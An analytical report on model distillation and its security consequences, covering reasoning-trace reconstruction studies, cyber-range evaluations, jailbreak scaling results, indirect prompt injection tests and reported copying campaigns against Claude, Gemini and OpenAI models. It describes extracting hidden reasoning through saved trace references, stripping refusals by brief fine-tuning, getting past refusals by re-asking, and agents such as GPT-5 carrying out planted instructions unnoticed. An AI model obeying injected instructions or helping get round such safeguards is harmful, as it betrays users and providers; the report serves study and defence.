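Programming results were poor with both kinds of training data. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, Qwen's score rose from 28.9 to 30.9 with reconstructed traces and to 33.2 with real ones. Llama's score fell from 13.1 to 8.8 with reconstructed traces and to 9.8 with real ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was too mathematical in style for programming tasks and that the test required a different answer format.

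The next experiment used GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model that returns only answers and summaries. Training the Qwen student directly on these lowered its MATH500 score from 71.2 to 19.8. Training it on reconstructed traces instead raised the score to 73.2 when the reconstructor had learned from the weak model, and to 76.0 when the reconstructor had learned from R1. The 10,000 queries cost $173.

With the weaker reconstructor, training raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 28.3 to 31.6, a gain of 3.3 points, or 6% of its gap with GPT-5.4 mini. The paper's headline comparison makes the gain look larger because its baseline is a student trained on the weak model's own traces, which had lowered that student's score to 19.7.

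The better reconstructor raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score substantially, to 43.7, but a student trained on R1's traces alone also scored 43.7. Llama did better with R1's traces alone on both tests. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks and anyone can download it, so a copier had little reason to pay for GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect reconstruction to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model the copier already has. Their experiment doesn't test that case, which is the one that matters most for a frontier developer.

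### Reconstruction from final answers alone

A provider could respond by removing the summaries. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that would be enough in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*. Their reconstructor, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, reconstructs the reasoning trace from only the question and the final answer. They trained it on examples from four open-weight model families to prefer the real trace behind an answer over a plausible substitute written by another model. They then tested it on answers from a fifth family, MiMo, whose traces were not in the training data.

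The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that scored 27.2 on GSM8K's school maths problems and 15.0 on MATH-500 before training. Its scores afterwards were:

| Teacher | GSM8K, real traces | GSM8K, reconstructed | MATH-500, real traces | MATH-500, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 49.3 | 57.9 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Kimi | 56.9 | 53.3 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| GLM | 48.4 | 52.6 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
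| MiMo | 54.0 | 49.6 | 18.6 | 22.6 |

The reconstructed traces did better in six of the eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, who saw the same thing in a few of their tests, point out that R1's real traces contain dead ends and backtracking. A reconstructor that already knows the answer tends to write a more direct solution, which may be easier for a small student to follow. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that the traces of some very strong teachers work poorly for small students. All of these scores come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

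The student's improvement over its starting point is harder to interpret. Before training, it scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%. The scoring program presumably couldn't read the format of its answers, so some of the gain on every test may come from learning the right format. On GPQA, a harder four-option science test, the student scored about 20% at best after training on reconstructed traces, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The maths results are therefore more informative, and the comparison between real and reconstructed traces is more reliable than the comparison with the untrained student.

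It's also unclear how much the student learned from the teacher. Yang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as good a teacher for small students as any of the larger models they tried. The reconstructor here is closely related to that model, so it may have produced much of the reasoning itself. The main comparisons don't include a student trained on Qwen3-4B's unaided solutions to the same problems, which would help to separate the teacher's contribution from the reconstructor's.

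Some evidence suggests that information from the teacher does get through. Shen and colleagues reconstructed traces for the same problem from two models' answers, keeping only pairs that reached the same result. An AI judge then compared both reconstructions with the real trace of one of the models. It chose the reconstruction based on that model's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model family, where 50% would be chance. The wording and layout of an answer therefore reveal a little about how the teacher works.

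When the teacher was the closed model GPT-5.6-Luna, the student trained on reconstructed traces scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 than the student trained on answers alone. No real traces were available to compare with the reconstructed ones.

How the reasoning is reconstructed makes a large difference. Shen and colleagues also tested an answer-only version of Zhang and colleagues' earlier method. With DeepSeek as teacher, it left their student at 28.5 on GSM8K, barely above its starting score and less than half of what the new method achieved. Asking DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM to write the reasoning behind DeepSeek's answers gave scores between 33.7 and 45.9. The two papers came less than a year apart, so a test that finds hidden reasoning to be safe may not stay valid for long.

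### Why later reinforcement learning can close the gap

All the academic results so far measure the student immediately after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would then continue with reinforcement learning, as developers usually do. In their experiments, reinforcement learning alone nearly always gave a more accurate model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results.

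The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The reconstructor was another 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with no special training for the task. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on reconstructed traces was worse than the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder maths tests, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. On the easier GSM8K, reconstructed traces sometimes caused the student to lose more of its existing ability.

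Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A security flaw, which they reported to the providers, gave them full traces from both models for comparison. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces from it, so they couldn't tell whether anything was lost.

The explanation begins with a limit of reinforcement learning. The student tries each problem several times, and training can only reward the correct attempts that it actually makes. If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

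pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student solves a hard problem on 0.1% of attempts before distillation, on 10% after training on reconstructed traces, and on 20% after training on real ones. With eight attempts, its chance of at least one success is:

| Student | Success per attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Reconstructed traces | 10% | 57% |
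| Real traces | 20% | 83% |

Without distillation, the student almost never produces a correct attempt to reward, so it learns very little from the problem. Both distilled students succeed often enough for training to reinforce what worked. Each reinforcement raises p, so the student that began at 10% can catch up with the one that began at 20%. The traces only need to make some of the student's attempts succeed. Javaheri and colleagues measured this directly and found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the student's chance of success over many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise its accuracy on a single attempt.

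The gap may also have disappeared because a 3-billion-parameter student reaches its own ceiling after enough training, whichever traces it started from. A larger student could benefit more from whatever the real traces contain and the reconstructed ones lack. The researchers didn't have the computing power to test this by applying reinforcement learning to a larger model.

OpenAI's result, in which exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, seems to contradict the Oxford-led team's, but the two comparisons probably differ. As O'Shei describes it, OpenAI's students trained on summaries, while the Oxford-led team first turned the summaries into full traces. The Qwen student's drop from 71.2 to 19.8 shows how much that step can matter. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was also light, and may have ended before the weaker student could catch up. Long programming and security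 tasks could also differ from maths, because a student has many more chances to go wrong before it receives any reward.

The same doubts apply to Anthropic's 8.6-point figure. 许's account mentions neither reconstruction nor later reinforcement learning. If the experiment used neither, the figure measures how much a copier loses by training on unaltered summaries, and an adaptive attacker would probably lose less.

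### Stronger teachers and hidden reasoning

On the present evidence, hiding the reasoning trace makes a model more expensive to copy but doesn't prevent copying. The copier must run a reconstructor and perhaps do more reinforcement learning, but Javaheri and colleagues consider the reconstruction cheap, and a large laboratory would do the reinforcement learning anyway. The evidence that reconstructed traces can replace real ones is stronger than the evidence that either kind transfers much of a frontier model's ability. The students had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most remained far behind their teachers.

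Most of the closed models in the academic studies were also not their developers' strongest. Javaheri and colleagues avoided the most capable ones partly for safety reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 is the most relevant teacher in these experiments, but the published comparison covers only one benchmark.

Hiding the trace could protect a stronger teacher more than a weaker one, because a reconstructor has to understand a solution well enough to fill in what is missing. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, a Qwen student scored 12 points higher on JEEBench when the reconstructor had learned from R1 rather than from the weak model. If a frontier model solves a problem with an idea that no open-weight model can follow, a summary may not be enough to rebuild the steps. The protection would then be greatest for the newest models and would decline as open-weight models improved. But following a solution is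 usually much easier than finding one, so a reconstructor could remain useful even when far weaker than the teacher. These experiments don't settle which effect is larger, because none varied the teacher's strength while keeping the reconstructor and student fixed.

Providers could also withhold more than the reasoning trace. Javaheri and colleagues point out that this would harm ordinary customers, because the useful parts of an answer are often the parts that help train a copy. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and a copier can train a model on those same steps.

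## Tests of strong models and their copies on security tasks

More capable models are much better at attacking computer systems, and they succeed more consistently. They aren't reliably better at resisting manipulation, which depends heavily on safety training and on the software around the model. The evidence about copies is more limited, but it suggests that a student model can acquire its teacher's dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards.

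### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

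AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded more often and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Another new range, Doing Life, includes basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the Doing Life scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

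| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
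| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish between models with similar scores. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much more informative, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would achieve that less than 5% of the time.

The Zero Energy result has other weaknesses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also arranged to test the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows what they can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

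### Finding flaws, exploiting them and fixing them

Writing an exploit, which turns a known flaw into a working attack, is a different skill from finding the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on both skills. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

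The gain in finding flaws is less clear. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations with access to it was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving such organisations up to $100 million in free use, so they may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Both matter because people have to check what the model finds.

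If older and smaller models already find many flaws, copying a frontier model adds little to a copier's ability to find them. It could add much more to the copier's ability to exploit them, because frontier models have a larger lead at that task.

Defenders do benefit from strong models. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The exercise does not show how much worse a cheaper model would have done.

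The evidence is weakest for writing secure code. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index focuses on defence, and it tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attackers. None tests the security of software that the model writes. Researchers have begun to build such tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions SEC-bench, which covers patching flaws, and SecureVibeBench, which covers the security of code written by AI agents. Scores on exploit benchmarks are a poor substitute, because a model that can exploit a flaw after reading a description of it understands that kind of flaw but could still introduce it while working on another task.

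### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone looking for flaws can run a model many times and keep the one attempt that works, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. A model that writes banking software or reads email from strangers has to be right every time. The pass@k formula given earlier covers the first case, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. For the second, if p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ, which is much lower:

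| Success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Less than 0.001% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |
| 97% | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A model that completes a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts is already very useful to an attacker who can try ten times, but the same success rate would be useless for a defensive task that has to work every time.

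Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail on the same point repeatedly, so researchers have to measure consistency directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) did this with questions that people find easy. The best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently. These figures don't give an error rate for security work, because the questions weren't about security, but they show that a model can score close to 100% on a benchmark and still be quite unreliable.

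More capable models have succeeded more consistently on attack tasks. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the limit for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt. However, these tasks are self-contained puzzles with a clear goal.

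Longer attacks with many stages are still difficult for most models. In results Epoch AI collected for CyScenarioBench, a set of such attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%.

### Talking a model into breaking its rules

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied how resistance to jailbreaks changes with capability, using more than 600 pairs of language models in which one model attacked the other. The attackers rewrote harmful requests as a human might, for example through role-play or emotional appeals. They had up to 25 attempts per request, and an attack counted as a success if any attempt worked.

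More capable targets held out better, and more capable attackers broke through more often. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They converted each score s to log-odds, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)), and defined the gap between attacker and target as:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The typical relationship across targets was:

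Success rate = 1/(1 + e^−(1.73δ − 0.79))

For example, the strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Applying the formula to invented pairs gives:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 75% | 80% | 22% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

A stronger target is therefore safer only as long as attackers don't catch up. Copying can help them catch up, and so make manipulation easier. Suppose a copier uses a frontier model's answers to raise a student's exam score from 62% to 75%, then removes any safety training the student has. By the formula, the copy would be more than twice as successful as the original student at jailbreaking a target that scores 80%. Any strong open-weight model would pose the same threat, whether or not its developer had copied anyone.

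The formula summarises past results and may not hold in every case. Panfilov and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, and noted that special training could make a weak model a much better attacker than its exam score would predict. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than to their scores in science and engineering. A student model that learned only maths and coding from its teacher might therefore be less effective at manipulation than expected from its overall score.

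### Instructions hidden in an agent's files

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that a model will read while doing a job for someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on 40 realistic computing jobs, such as fixing errors and setting up software. They planted instructions in the material the models had to read, covering 56 kinds of attack, such as stealing passwords or weakening security settings. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

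Capability predicted resistance to attacks only weakly. The correlation between a model's MMLU-Pro score and the share of attacks that succeeded was −0.28, where −1 would mean resistance rose perfectly in line with capability. With fewer than 20 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The chart of these scores also leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study.

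An AI judge read the record of each run and decided whether the attack had succeeded. Separate automatic checks looked for concrete evidence, such as changed passwords or stolen files.

| Model | Jobs completed without an attack | Successful attacks, AI judge | Successful attacks, automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
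| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 completed far more tasks than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, but attackers succeeded against it three times as often. It often treated the instructions they had planted as a necessary part of the task and carried them out. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

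Weak models can also look safer than they are, because they may try to follow an attacker's instruction and fail. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only 17.5% of ordinary jobs, so it had few chances to complete an attacker's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The result also depends on the program that connects the model to the computer. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple set-up and repeated them in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22% worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they repeated only successful attacks, and some of those might also have failed on a second try in the original set-up. Even so, the figures for each model are better for comparing models in one set-up than for predicting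 how often attacks succeed in commercial products.

### Capability or safety training?

Newer models usually have both more capability and more safety training, so a simple correlation can't show which of the two makes them harder to manipulate. Exceptions to the trend are more informative. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Meta's Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models were more capable but followed the general trend. Heavy safety training can therefore protect a weak model against a much stronger attacker.

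Greater capability may help a model apply its rules to disguised requests, but only if safety training has given it those rules. To prepare their attacker models, Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models by training them briefly on about 1,500 harmful examples, while keeping their general abilities.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in small models. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, they tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters against 12 kinds of attack. Resistance depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. In most cases, models trained only on example answers were 10% to 40% more resistant than related models that had then also learned which of two answers people prefer. More training text helped against simple attacks but not against advanced ones.

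This doesn't contradict the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues tested only small models, and a trend that is clear across a wide range of capability can disappear within a narrow one. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to capability. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that training matters than that capability has no effect.

Instructions alone can also make a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models against a set of particularly effective attacks, which succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. Explicitly warning the models about planted instructions cut this to 14.3% without changing their capability. The warning also lowered Gemma-3-12B's job completion rate by 16.9 percentage points and raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42.4 points.

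A developer who wants a model that is hard to manipulate can't just choose the most capable one. Much of the protection comes from training and surrounding software, which the developer could also give to a weaker model. This weakens the supposed trade-off between security and resistance to copying, at least for jobs where manipulation is the main danger.

### Skills that a student picks up

Distillation can make a student model better at hacking even if the copier never asks the teacher about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, models distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when their training data contained little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the student learning to reason better in general, which helps with almost any task.

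The explanation is plausible because a student usually starts as an open-weight model already trained on a lot of text about computer security. It may be able to recognise a certain flaw but not to keep track of a long investigation, test its guesses and recover from mistakes. Training on traces of ordinary programming could give it those skills. Much of the dangerous knowledge would then come from the student's own pretraining, and the teacher would supply the ability to use it. The maths experiments described earlier offer some support, since students varied widely in how much they gained from the same traces.

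Anthropic gives no scores, doesn't name the students and doesn't report how they performed before distillation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Its claim deserves some weight because few others could run the experiment, but it doesn't show how close a student came to its teacher. OpenAI found that students learned defensive security work better from exact traces than from summaries. This suggests that security skills can be deliberately copied to some extent, but it doesn't show whether they also arise from unrelated data.

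If the effect is large, a provider can't protect its model's cyber skills just by refusing questions about hacking, because the ordinary coding answers that most customers pay for would also pass on part of the ability. Refusals could still protect specialised knowledge that the student lacks. Long attacks, where most models still fail, may also be hard to learn without examples.

### Safeguards that stay behind

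Anthropic also states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. Some of them can't, because they are not part of the model and do not appear in the answers that a copier collects. For example, a provider can monitor how people use its service, ban accounts and run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests.

A student could in principle learn to refuse, since refusals are part of the original model's behaviour. But a model refuses only when someone asks for something harmful. A copier who sends coding and maths questions will collect very few refusals, and would probably discard those as useless for training. General reasoning appears in nearly every answer. This would explain how a student could learn hacking skills from data that barely mentions hacking, without learning to refuse requests to use them. The image classifiers differ because a model's robustness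 affects its answers to ordinary images, so it can pass to a copy.

A copier who wanted to reproduce the teacher's refusals could ask it harmful questions and train the student on the responses. The student might still resist jailbreaks less well than the teacher, because it would have learned only from the attacks that the copier thought to include.

Traits can pass from a teacher model to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. As the blog rentierdigital.xyz recounts, they filtered out anything that might hint at owls and trained a student on the rest. The student then chose owls more often than a control group did. The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to give evasive or false answers, this time using filtered reasoning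 traces.

Safety habits and hidden faults might pass to a student in the same way. But in these experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models. One explanation is that a small change to the teacher shifts all its outputs slightly, and training an almost identical network on those outputs pushes its parameters in the same direction. Training a different network on the same outputs would not have this effect. Someone copying a closed frontier model doesn't have its base model, so their student is unlikely to pick up the teacher's safety habits or hidden faults this way. This is a more realistic concern for a developer distilling its own models, or for a business that has adapted a public one.

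### Chinese open-weight models

Tests of leading Chinese models show what rivals have achieved in practice. Anthropic accuses several of their developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models), of training on Claude's answers. But these companies also pretrain their own models and do their own reinforcement learning, so it's hard to tell how much of what they achieved came from copying.

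NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. One test was ExploitBench, where a model receives a known flaw and has to build a complete exploit. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

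Open models looked closer to the frontier when AISI compared them with older closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short security tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on the long ranges. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The frontier was moving quickly, so even a short delay could produce a large gap in scores.

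Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few months after Kimi K3, has caught up with the frontier of June 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it and Claude Mythos 5 performed about equally on three new ranges, although neither solved Zero Energy. AISI thinks the delay has stayed roughly the same while the level of skill that anyone can download has risen. Other open models are less consistent. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model.

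These results are consistent with successful distillation, but also with improvements in the developers' own training. GLM-5.3 is poor evidence that cyber skills arise from unrelated data, because Anthropic says Zhipu deliberately sought such skills from US models before releasing it.

Low prices make inconsistent models more useful because an attacker can run them more times. In AISI's July tests, a full range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

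These models had weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks, so AISI didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. An older comparison by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, also found differences in jailbreak resistance. DeepSeek's models partly resisted some automated attacks but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training.

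These weaknesses have simpler explanations than distillation. A developer may have done little safety training. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model, and anyone can train the model to stop refusing requests. These explanations would also apply to an open-weight model that had never been trained on the answers of another company's model.

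Distillation doesn't have to produce a weakly safeguarded model. Google trained Gemma-3-27B using distillation from a larger model, and only 13.8% of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks succeeded against it, compared with the average of 19.6%. Google could add its own safety training, and so could a company that copies someone else's model. To measure how much distillation itself weakens a model's refusals, researchers would have to test the same student before and after training it on a teacher's answers. Anthropic has not published such figures for its students.

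## Observed copying of deployed models

Anthropic alone has reported more than 200 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Chinese laboratories using its outputs to build rival models. Such reports show that copiers usually choose the strongest model they can access, although Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's best public model because its safeguards interfered. It is much less clear how much copying improved their own models. The best open-weight models are now roughly three to seven months behind the leaders, depending on the test. That gap may have shrunk slightly as the leaders improved, but distillation is only one possible reason.

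### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and collect over 16 million exchanges (prompts with Claude's responses). Anthropic said MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, targeting coding and the use of software tools. It said Moonshot collected 3.4 million, targeting similar skills as well as computer vision and operating a computer.

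DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked Claude to score answers against a list of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

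The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit its published product plans.

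### Larger campaigns from March to July 2026

In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collecting reasoning traces |
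| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Collecting traces, answering its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Collecting traces, answering its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Collecting and cleaning traces, grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replaying its users' conversations, grading |

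Moonshot's total was larger than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic may have picked periods when each campaign was busy, so the averages are a poor guide to how much any company collected over a year.

Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, the company used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. The campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

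Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests. DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code. Both companies saved exchanges for training.

The two companies also found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the hidden trace, which lets Claude continue its earlier reasoning in later requests. The companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full traces. Another laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A persistent copier can therefore get much more from an interface than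 an ordinary customer does, so comparing models by what their providers officially show can be misleading.

Zhipu collected traces from Claude Opus 4.8 through 273 accounts, then sent them back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Xiaomi took users' conversations with its own MiMo models and ran them through Claude to get new responses. Most of the requests to Claude began as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial to gather conversations for this purpose.

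The remaining two companies show how a copier can obtain outputs without sending the original prompts itself. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' prompts and the models' responses.

### Reports from Google, OpenAI and the US government

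Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes attempts to copy Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world, not just in China. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts that told the model to reason in the user's language, apparently to collect full reasoning traces in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It saw no direct attacks on its leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracked in 2025.

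OpenAI made its accusations in a letter to a US House committee in February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo report that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. Just Security quotes OpenAI's further claim in the letter that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

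The broadest accusation comes from the US government. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of distilling US models. The agencies believe these companies have taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other companies' models.

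Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates R1's release to January 2025, and both US models came out in the second half of that year. The list may also cover later updates to DeepSeek's models, but in that case the stated dates are wrong.

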